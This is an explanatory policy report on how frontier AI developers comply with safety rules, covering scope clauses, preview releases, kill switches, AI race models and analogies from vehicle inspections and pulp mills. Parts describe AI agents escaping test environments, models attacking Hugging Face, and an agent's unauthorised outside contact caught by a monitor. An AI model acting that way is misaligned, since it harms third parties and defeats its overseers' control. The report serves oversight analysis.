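The difference matters because internal use has other dangers. Transformer points out that researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's guardrails, so a malicious employee could use one to plan a cyberattack. The model would be following instructions without circumventing anything. An agent that escapes its test environment fits OpenAI's clause better, but the
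 words "in some cases" let OpenAI decide which escapes count.

OpenAI can answer by pointing to the rest of the document, where it writes that risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life, and that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could take the scope clause as a clumsy description of a broader practice. The practice has become broader since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, and that OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment and live monitoring at that stage.

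The scope clause is better evidence of which promises the state could enforce against OpenAI than of whether the company neglects internal use, for which it is weak evidence. If OpenAI stopped monitoring employees' use next year, the attorney general would have to start from a clause in which the company promises coverage only "in some cases".

### Experimental and preview releases

A label can also move a public product outside a rule. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, and within a week it opened the model to everyone using the Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had held the card back because the release was experimental, but had already tested the model for safety, including by trying to make it misbehave.

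Google's explanation is reasonable for a small trial, in which a company wants feedback before committing to a final version. It is much less convincing once anyone with an account can use the model, because the public faces the same risks whatever the label. The tests may have been thorough, but outsiders could not check them during the model's first three weeks.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained a similar boundary. The company promised that once a model reached a dangerous capability level, an internal governance body would approve the safety case (the argument that the safeguards are adequate) before "general availability", a term software companies often use to distinguish a full release from a preview. Read literally, the promise did not require approval before an experimental release.

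SB 53 leaves less room for this. Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that let a few outside testers try a model would not need to publish a transparency report first, which is sensible because their findings may belong in it. But a company that offered a "preview" to millions of people would struggle to show that evaluation was its main purpose. A company can also publish documentation with a preview, as OpenAI did when it released a system card with its preview of GPT-5.6.

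### Who can stop a launch or a training run

OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented. Under its 2023 framework, the board could veto decisions on developing and releasing models, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). According to OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior executives can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisers therefore cannot stop a launch by themselves.

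The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that OpenAI's four-person board committee has the authority to halt a release, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Altman had left the committee the year before. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said it can ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards are in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one.

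Authority over training runs has changed more since the Hugging Face attack. Staff who saw an alert in June let the evaluation continue. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, safety, security and research teams receive any alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

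In November OpenAI added a system called Control Room. Each research job has an identifier, and before producing output, the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that output ends at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. A researcher or a monitoring system can give that order. The monitor, itself an AI model, detected an agent's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot in September, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

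These measures bring the rule into the research teams' daily work, which a contained rule would not reach. Their effect depends on how often anyone uses them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job.

Other developers' arrangements are less specific or depend more on one person. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's framework referred to an "appropriate corporate governance function" but did not specify its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so an internal safety group can stop a launch only if he allows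 it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such gaps systematically. They combined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents into a description of a typical developer, then checked whether someone was responsible for each safety decision about internal use. The documents named nobody with the power to pause or restrict a model, and nobody responsible for the catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires. They named someone who could approve temporary use of a model before its audit was complete, but nobody who could withdraw that approval.

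Carlucci and colleagues stress that the missing people may exist inside the companies. They also published in June, before OpenAI announced its new rules on pausing. The asymmetry still matters, because someone whose job is to permit things will receive requests every week, while a power to stop things is easy to leave unused when it belongs to nobody in particular. Limited staff time also restricts oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that human reviewers at Anthropic read about 30 summaries a week of what the company's internal coding agents have done.

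### Reasonable boundaries and evasive ones

Specialist units have advantages. Few engineers can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a team that does nothing else will get better at it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's finding about employers who put someone in charge of diversity also supports assigning responsibility to specific people. If a developer made safety everybody's job without putting anyone in charge, the rule could in practice fail to reach any part of the company.

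Rules also need limits. A developer may run thousands of small experiments for each model it releases, and a full risk assessment of every one would take up the time of the people who should be examining the few dangerous ones. Legislators set such limits themselves, as California did with its computing threshold. People inside a company who want a narrower rule may also have reasons other than their own convenience. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 American surgical programmes to keep or relax the limits on individual shifts, with the 80-hour week in force for all. Deaths and serious complications were no more common where the limits were looser. This gives some support to the surgeons who objected to rigid shifts, but the trial did not test the weekly limit that Bayshore's interns were exceeding.

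The best clue to why a company excludes some models from a rule is when it does so. A company that excludes small experiments before it has tested anything is probably saving effort. If it calls a model experimental only after a worrying test result, or when the documents are late, it is probably trying to avoid the rule. It also matters whether the excluded models are less dangerous than the covered ones. There is no obvious reason to apply lighter rules to an "experimental" model that the company advertises as its most capable.

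How a company responds to danger outside a rule's scope can also indicate whether it is using the boundary to avoid the rule. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the 30-minute rule from training and evaluation to every use of Astra that involved tools. A company trying to avoid the rule would have had little reason to do that. Moving risky work from a covered category into an exempt one would suggest avoidance, particularly if employees cited the paperwork as the reason in internal messages.

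The most useful evidence about a safety team would be a list of its objections and what managers did about each. A team that has never delayed a launch may work for a careful company that fixes problems early, or it may have learned that objecting is pointless. In the first case, the list would show models changed before release, and in the second, warnings followed by launches on the original date.

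## How competition between companies changes compliance

When a safety team delays a launch, the company loses more if a rival is about to release a similar product. Competition can therefore lead a company to comply minimally with a rule it would otherwise have followed in full. It can also make companies more careful. Which effect occurs depends on features of the market that outsiders can partly observe.

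### Why rivalry might erode safety

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Safety costs time or money.
2. Rivals gain when one company bears that cost and they don't.
3. Customers can't see which product is safer.
4. Enforcement is too weak to cancel the gain from cutting corners.

If all four hold, a company that complies fully loses business to one that doesn't and gets nothing in return. Each company then takes fewer precautions than it would if it could count on its rivals to take them too.

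Each premise can be false. Some safeguards improve the product, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, and these give the careful company a competitive advantage. A delay also does the company little harm if customers are slow to switch, or if it is so far ahead that no competitor can catch up during an extra month of testing.

Customers who can tell which product is safer may pay more for it, but only if the harm would fall on them. A business will avoid an AI agent that deletes its files, though it has much less reason to avoid a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, even if it knows about the problem.

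Strong enforcement can remove the gain from breaking a rule, but the same fine deters less when companies compete closely, because a week's lead is worth more. But competition also gives companies a motive to watch and report their rivals, which could raise the chance of detection.

### A model of a race to build the first powerful AI

The pressure is greatest when whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race with a few quantities:

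- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the team's level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

In one model of a race to build the first powerful AI, the team with the highest score wins. A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precautions, s, so precautions slow it down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Capability ranges from 0 to µ, and when µ is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by skipping precautions. When µ is 1, for example, a team with no capability and no precautions ties with the most capable team possible if that team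 takes every precaution.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The team also faces an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team still gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to lower its own safety level.

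The prize shrinks as precautions fall, because a win is worth only s. The cutting stops at s = 0.5, where lowering s by another 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005. This is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses

s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither has gained an advantage, because each still wins half the time.

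The result changes when teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to keep its safety level, s, low enough that the second team has no reason to undercut it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ to win, for a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore gains it nothing as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With e at 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 can have a safety level of at most 0.2.

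The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

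Throughout the model, risk is lowest when teams don't know how close anyone is to winning, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This gives little reason to oppose transparency laws such as SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safeguards and risk assessments. Rivals can learn something about the race from a system card that also advertises a model's abilities, but a developer selling the model would advertise them anyway.

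### Which assumptions drive the result

In this model, enmity (e) has the largest effect on how many precautions a team cuts. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI and has no reason to cut any. The exchange rate between safety and speed (µ) matters almost as much, because a team gains little from recklessness when µ is high.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms all the companies equally. In a different race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that skip safety are faster and save money, but they alone suffer any setback, so the risk works partly like a fine. The distinction between shared harm and harm to the company responsible fits the chemical industry's record under Responsible Care, which was better on accidents than on pollution.

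*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared disaster may not stop a race by itself. Investors usually gain by waiting when a mistake would be costly, but the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and in the paper's model competitors keep racing however large the catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Models of this kind can show which beliefs would produce a race, but not which beliefs executives or governments hold.

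Armstrong and colleagues also left out customers, regulators and second chances. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, and the lead changes hands. Their products can embarrass them long before anyone wins the race. OpenAI paused a major training run in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, although no agreement required its rivals to wait. Armstrong's model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous than for predicting how dangerous the present one is, and its percentages are illustrations.

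### Vehicle inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars meet emissions standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used data on 28 million of these tests, which 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition as the number of other test stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each garage, which averaged 1.6.

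New York State fixed the price of an emissions test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. Customers mainly wanted their cars to pass, because a failed test could mean expensive repairs while other people breathed most of the pollution. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Failing a car could therefore lose a garage far more than the test fee, since servicing and repairing a single car could bring in over $2,200 a year.

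Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so this increase turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimated that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a competitor within two blocks.

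To check whether garages are closer together in places where cars are cleaner, the researchers looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These stations can't lose customers, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

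The best evidence of manipulation is that competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had little effect on newer cars. The older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before an inspection, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which finish only after substantial driving. The test allowed the older cars to have two unfinished checks and newer cars only one.

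Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't be certain the result is causal, because garages choose where to open. But any alternative explanation would have to account for the exceptions as well as the main effect. The study probably understates competition, since many drivers will travel more than two blocks for a better result.

New garages responded to nearby competitors much more strongly than established ones did, but they were stricter than average where they had no competitor nearby. This suggests that many of them cheated to win customers rather than out of habitual carelessness. Weak enforcement can't fully explain the cheating either, because in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

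Barahona, Montero and Skorin reach a similar conclusion in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a study of vehicle inspections in Chile. They found that misreporting emerged as soon as inspectors had to compete. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without worsening the service. Inspectors could still compete beforehand for the right to serve a market.

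These garages were inspectors, so their closest parallel in AI is the private evaluators and auditors that several proposals would create, especially if developers could choose among them. Developers are a looser parallel. Some users prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, so a developer could win them over by weakening its filters. But a developer can lose its business if its model causes a disaster, whereas nobody can trace a child's asthma to one lenient garage.

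The difference between older and newer cars also suggests a remedy that doesn't limit competition. Allowing one fewer unfinished check almost eliminated the effect of competition. An AI evaluation that developers or auditors can't easily manipulate might help as much as limiting the number of competitors.

### When competition raises standards

Competition improves quality in many markets. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research on airlines, supermarkets and hospitals, where companies risk losing customers through late flights, empty shelves or poor health outcomes. Customers in these markets often notice poor quality and suffer from it themselves. Studies of how much stock businesses hold, though, have found that competition can have effects in both directions.

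The drivers in New York could also judge quality, but they wanted something the law prohibited. Transparency laws therefore help most where customers already want safety but lack information about it. A hospital choosing an AI system might compare published tests of how often each system gives dangerous medical advice. Published tests of whether a model helps with weapons are less likely to change what the hospital buys, though they may influence governments, investors and staff.

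Competition can also lead a careful company to support regulation. Suppose two extra weeks of testing would cost a developer $100 million in lost business if it tested alone, but only $10 million if every developer did the same. The developer might refuse to test voluntarily but still campaign for a law requiring the test, because the law would reduce its cost of testing by $90 million.

Regulators have used the same reasoning. When New York took action against lenient garages, officials said fraudulent inspections created "an unfair competitive advantage" over lawful ones. OpenAI may have had a similar motive when it asked California to require stricter monitoring. Some companies support rules to keep competitors out, so a company's call for regulation is more convincing if it includes checks on the company itself and exemptions for small developers.

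### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Developers' own safety frameworks allow for this competitive pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which would reduce the benefit of OpenAI's safeguards. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area.

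OpenAI may make this change only if it judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, citing Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The concern is understandable because the clause weakens OpenAI's promise when a rival behaves badly, which may be when the public most needs protection. The conditions partly address this, since OpenAI can't rely on a rumour about a rival's plans, and it can't lower its safeguards secretly without breaking its own policy.

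They leave two gaps. One is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone else. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, OpenAI's scored 90, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 40. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had barely changed, it could lower its safeguards to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. If other developers had the same clause, they could all end up just above 40.

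The other gap is that small increases in risk add up. If ten developers each release a model that raises the risk by 2%, each may consider its contribution too small to matter, but together they raise the risk by about a fifth. This may be one reason the EU's AI Office wants to allow such "marginal risk" reasoning only in exceptional circumstances.

The clause may matter less in practice than OpenAI or its critics suggest, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards without it by amending its framework. If so, the conditions would be a small gain for the public, since they describe in advance what OpenAI should have to show before lowering its safeguards.

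### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, regardless of what other developers did.

The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry as a whole make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse such models.

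In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. The appendix was still part of the policy in July 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

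Anthropic describes the difficulty as a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. (Karnofsky added that the old rule put pressure on staff to find that models were not dangerous.)

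Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Changing the policy in advance was more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. But the promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it when that disadvantage began to look real. Legislators who had counted on at least one developer to stop can no longer count on that.

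The race model gives the critics some unexpected support. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens when one team commits to complete safety, but their assumptions are sufficient to do so. Take the earlier example of two teams that don't know their capabilities, with µ and e both 1. If one team commits to s = 1 and its rival believes it, the rival's chance of winning is 1 − s²/2, where s is the rival's own safety level. Its expected payoff is

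s(1 − s²/2)

This is highest when s is about 0.82. The rival then wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12% instead of 50%. Even the committed team does better than in the original race, with a payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. The rival is more careful because it can cut fewer precautions and still beat a team that won't cut any.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the example assumes a single rival that dislikes disasters and takes only the risks it needs to win. Anthropic's argument concerns developers that would be careless whatever it did, or that are mainly racing one another. Its old policy also required it to stop, whereas the committed team in the example keeps racing carefully. The disagreement therefore depends on why other developers cut precautions, and nobody has published good evidence on that. If they do it because Anthropic is close behind them, unilateral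 restraint makes them safer; otherwise, it mostly removes a careful competitor.

OpenAI's clause commits it to keeping its safeguards unless a rival behaves worse, while Anthropic's commits it to following its most demanding recommendations only if it is confident that its rivals do the same. Promises like Anthropic's could in principle hold a whole industry to a high standard, but no developer will start if each waits for proof that the others have.

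### Calls to slow down together

Developers could escape that deadlock by agreeing on a pace. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Musk posted that "Dario is right", while Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

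Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay does show that a company can postpone a launch without an agreement. But a company can more easily tolerate an occasional delay that it chooses than a long one that its rivals can exploit.

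Anthropic and OpenAI unilaterally promised to accept embedded evaluators, a measure that by itself does little to slow them down. The evaluators could, however, check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

Checking matters in the race model because a team can gain by secretly breaking a safety agreement. If both teams in the example agree to take every precaution, each team's payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. A team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.82, as before, would raise its payoff to about 0.54. An expected penalty slightly above that gain of about 0.04 would deter both teams from cheating.

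The required expected penalty is small compared with the value of winning but large compared with existing fines. If winning were worth $100 billion, the expected penalty would have to exceed about $4.4 billion, which is more than seven times the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

Companies that deal with one another repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without fines, because each knows that cheating now will end the cooperation later. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) lists the usual conditions: the parties must be patient, their dealings must continue indefinitely, and everyone must be able to see what the others do. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Embedded evaluators could make it easier to see what each company does, but patience is harder to create, because a company that expects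 its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later cooperation.

Antitrust law would also be an obstacle to an agreement between companies. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse choices. Companies that wanted to keep development at a safe pace would probably need a government to authorise their agreement or to impose the limits itself.

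### Companies outside an agreement

Even a well-enforced agreement relieves competitive pressure only among its members. Suppose the leading developers agree to slow down and lose six months of progress. If the strongest outsider was eight months behind, they still lead by two months, but if it was four months behind, it now leads by two. The members can therefore slow down without falling behind for only about as long as their lead lasts, and each will feel more pressure to leave the agreement as the outsider catches up.

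This simple picture assumes that outsiders advance at the same speed whatever the leaders do. Some outsiders learn from the leaders' published methods and released models, so slowing the leaders could slow these outsiders too. It could also speed outsiders up, if investors and researchers who dislike the limits move to companies outside the agreement.

Companies and states outside a safety regime also make safety more expensive for its members. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. Members would not have to protect their model weights from one another. The more powerful the outsiders are, the more members would have to spend on protecting their models, and the more they could lose by waiting.

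When an agreement limits one form of competition, companies can also compete harder in another. New York fixed the price of a vehicle inspection, and garages competed on leniency instead. If AI developers agreed to limit the size of training runs, they might compete in ways the agreement didn't cover, such as giving internal AI agents more freedom to speed up research. The public could then face more risk from internal use even if every company kept to the limit.

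A law that controls access to a market can bind some companies that don't join a private agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a developer that stays out of an industry pact must still meet the Act's requirements to sell there. Companies that want European customers therefore lose much of the advantage of staying out. The Act does little to constrain a developer that sells only outside the EU or keeps its most capable model for its own use.

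## When companies comply in substance, and other explanations for poor compliance

Some companies do more than a safety rule requires, even in highly competitive industries. Pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, use large amounts of chemicals. They sell a commodity and make good profits only in some years, so they have a reason to spend as little as possible on controlling pollution.

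### Pulp mills that polluted less than the law allowed

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in British Columbia, Washington State, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand for *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003). They interviewed managers at every mill, spoke to regulators and environmental activists who knew the mills, and collected data on water pollution for 1998 and 1999. All the mills generally complied with their permits. An earlier paper on the same mills, *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), reported that the mills discharged on average only 37% of what their permits allowed for two standard pollutants.

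The mills still differed widely. The three cleanest discharged 23% as much organic pollution as the three dirtiest. Tougher enforcement did not explain the gap. American regulators punish violations more readily than those in the other three countries, but the American mills were as likely to rank in the bottom half as in the top half. Mills in the same state or province differed as much as mills in different states or provinces.

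The law still mattered a great deal. Mills made their largest cuts in pollution by installing expensive equipment, such as wastewater treatment plants, often because a rule required it or soon would. The law narrowed the differences between mills, and other pressures influenced which of them went further.

One of those pressures came from the neighbours. Two American mills operated under the same state and federal laws. One stood on a city waterfront in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met local activists two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and left foam in the bay, the company closed the mill, then called the regulator and the community. The other was the main employer in a small, isolated town. It discharged far more organic pollution, although its parent company was larger and had a better profit margin than most in the study.

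Managers' attitudes mattered too. The researchers sorted the mills into types, from "Reluctant Compliers" to "True Believers", by how actively managers looked for environmental problems, responded to criticism and made good practice routine. Mills closer to the "True Believer" end tended to release less organic pollution, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect). Among the seven American mills with data on chemical spills, the True Believers had none in two years.

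These results probably overstate how well the industry behaved. The researchers rated the managers after long interviews about each mill's environmental history, so the ratings were not fully independent of the results. They also chose three mills for their excellent reputations and needed consent from every mill, which they noted laggards tend to refuse. Their 2002 paper cites federal figures for 1998 and 1999 showing that 43% of American pulp mills were in significant non-compliance with clean water rules. That rate was lower than in most other heavily polluting industries, but much higher than at the mills they visited.

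Cost also limited how far even committed managers could go. One mill tried bleaching its pulp entirely without chlorine but stopped because it lost too much money. None of the 14 mills eliminated its discharges, which would have required very expensive engineering.

The permits resembled SB 53 in that mills had to write their own plans for reducing some emissions and hazards, and the plans then became binding. But regulators first reviewed each plan and sometimes renegotiated it. California makes a developer's framework binding without such a review, so a developer can commit to very little. The mills' neighbours could also notice problems more easily than the public can with AI, because they could smell a pulp mill and see its foam.

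### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The mill study shows that companies sometimes exceed the law but provides less evidence about when they keep a specific promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of them then improved their compliance.

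Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

One plausible reason that surveillance helps and threats don't is that regular inspections keep managers' attention on a promise for years, while a company that signs up to escape a threat has what it wanted as soon as it signs. Regulators may also have threatened the companies they already distrusted, in which case the threats would reflect those companies' reluctance to comply rather than cause it. Short and Toffel still wrote that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

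AI developers meet only one of these two conditions. Several developers published safety frameworks before they faced fines under any law, which is a good sign on this evidence. But SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections in California, and the EU's AI Office gained its power to evaluate models only in August 2026. The finding about past records suggests that regulators should look first at developers that broke earlier voluntary promises, such as those that missed the deadline they accepted in Seoul.

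### When the rule is unclear

A company may comply poorly because it doesn't understand what a rule requires, not because it is resisting. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI because nobody yet knows which specific measures work best. It notes that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, but that broad principles leave companies less certain about what is required and are more expensive to enforce. It therefore also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. California adopted the broad wording without the close oversight, so a developer that honestly misreads its duties may not find out for a long time.

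A company that is honestly confused about a rule should sometimes do more than the rule requires and sometimes less. If a developer faced six unclear clauses and was equally likely to read each one either way, it would choose the cheaper reading all six times only 1 time in 64. Real clauses are rarely so balanced, especially if the company drafted them, so a better test would be to show them to lawyers who don't know which reading costs more and compare their answers with the company's. A confused company should also change its conduct once a regulator explains the rule, whereas a company that is resisting the rule is more likely to find another unclear phrase to rely on.

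When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it interpreted its framework strictly on one point and narrowly on another. Those two interpretations are too little evidence to tell whether the company was confused or acting in its own interest.

### When the company lacks the means

A company may also know what a rule requires but lack the means to comply. At the pulp mills, pollution at the end of the 1990s was not related to the parent companies' profits at the time. But mills whose parents had earned higher margins early in the decade were generally cleaner, probably because control equipment takes years to finance and install. If money is the obstacle, compliance should improve some time after the company has the money. A company short of resources should still perform duties that require few resources. Printing a model's risk tier in a system card takes OpenAI almost no resources,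 so lack of means can't explain why the tiers were missing.

Frontier developers can raise enormous sums, so they are more likely to lack staff or reliable methods than money. But a company that can't yet make an activity safe can usually stop it while it works on the problem. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra and other cyber-related jobs. Not enough of that work was in suitable environments, so OpenAI left "a significant number of workloads" paused until it could move and upgrade them. A developer that kept going in the same position, citing a lack of capacity, would have been choosing speed over safety.

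Lack of means explains less of what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company had switched off its product safeguards as part of its testing procedure. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off, because testers can't measure how well a model carries out harmful requests if it refuses them. But the test environment's isolation then had to work without them. OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't know how to build an environment its models couldn't escape, though this would also have been a reason to delay the test.

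### When the rule is unreasonable

A company may understand a rule and be able to follow it, but think it pointless. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued that a rule that makes sense for a whole industry can be senseless at a particular site, and that an inspector who enforces it to the letter anyway provokes legalism, in which managers contest every citation and hand over only the information the law requires. Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to be flexible with companies that cooperate and to keep strong penalties in reserve for those that don't.

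The mill study offers only weak support for the theory that strict enforcement provokes resistance. A company with mills in both Canada and the United States complained of an American "enforcement frenzy" and praised Canadian officials for working with it towards a goal. But the American mills were no dirtier than the Canadian ones. Gunningham and colleagues also cite Kathryn Harrison's earlier finding that American mills complied better than Canadian ones with limits on organic pollution. Deterrence and resentment may have partly cancelled each other out.

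A company that objects to an unreasonable rule should be willing to serve the rule's purpose in another way. Suppose a regulator requires an obsolete test. A developer that skips it has a good case if it runs a harder test and publishes the result, but not if it runs nothing. If the regulator then allows any equally demanding test, the developer that ran the harder one should have no further complaint.

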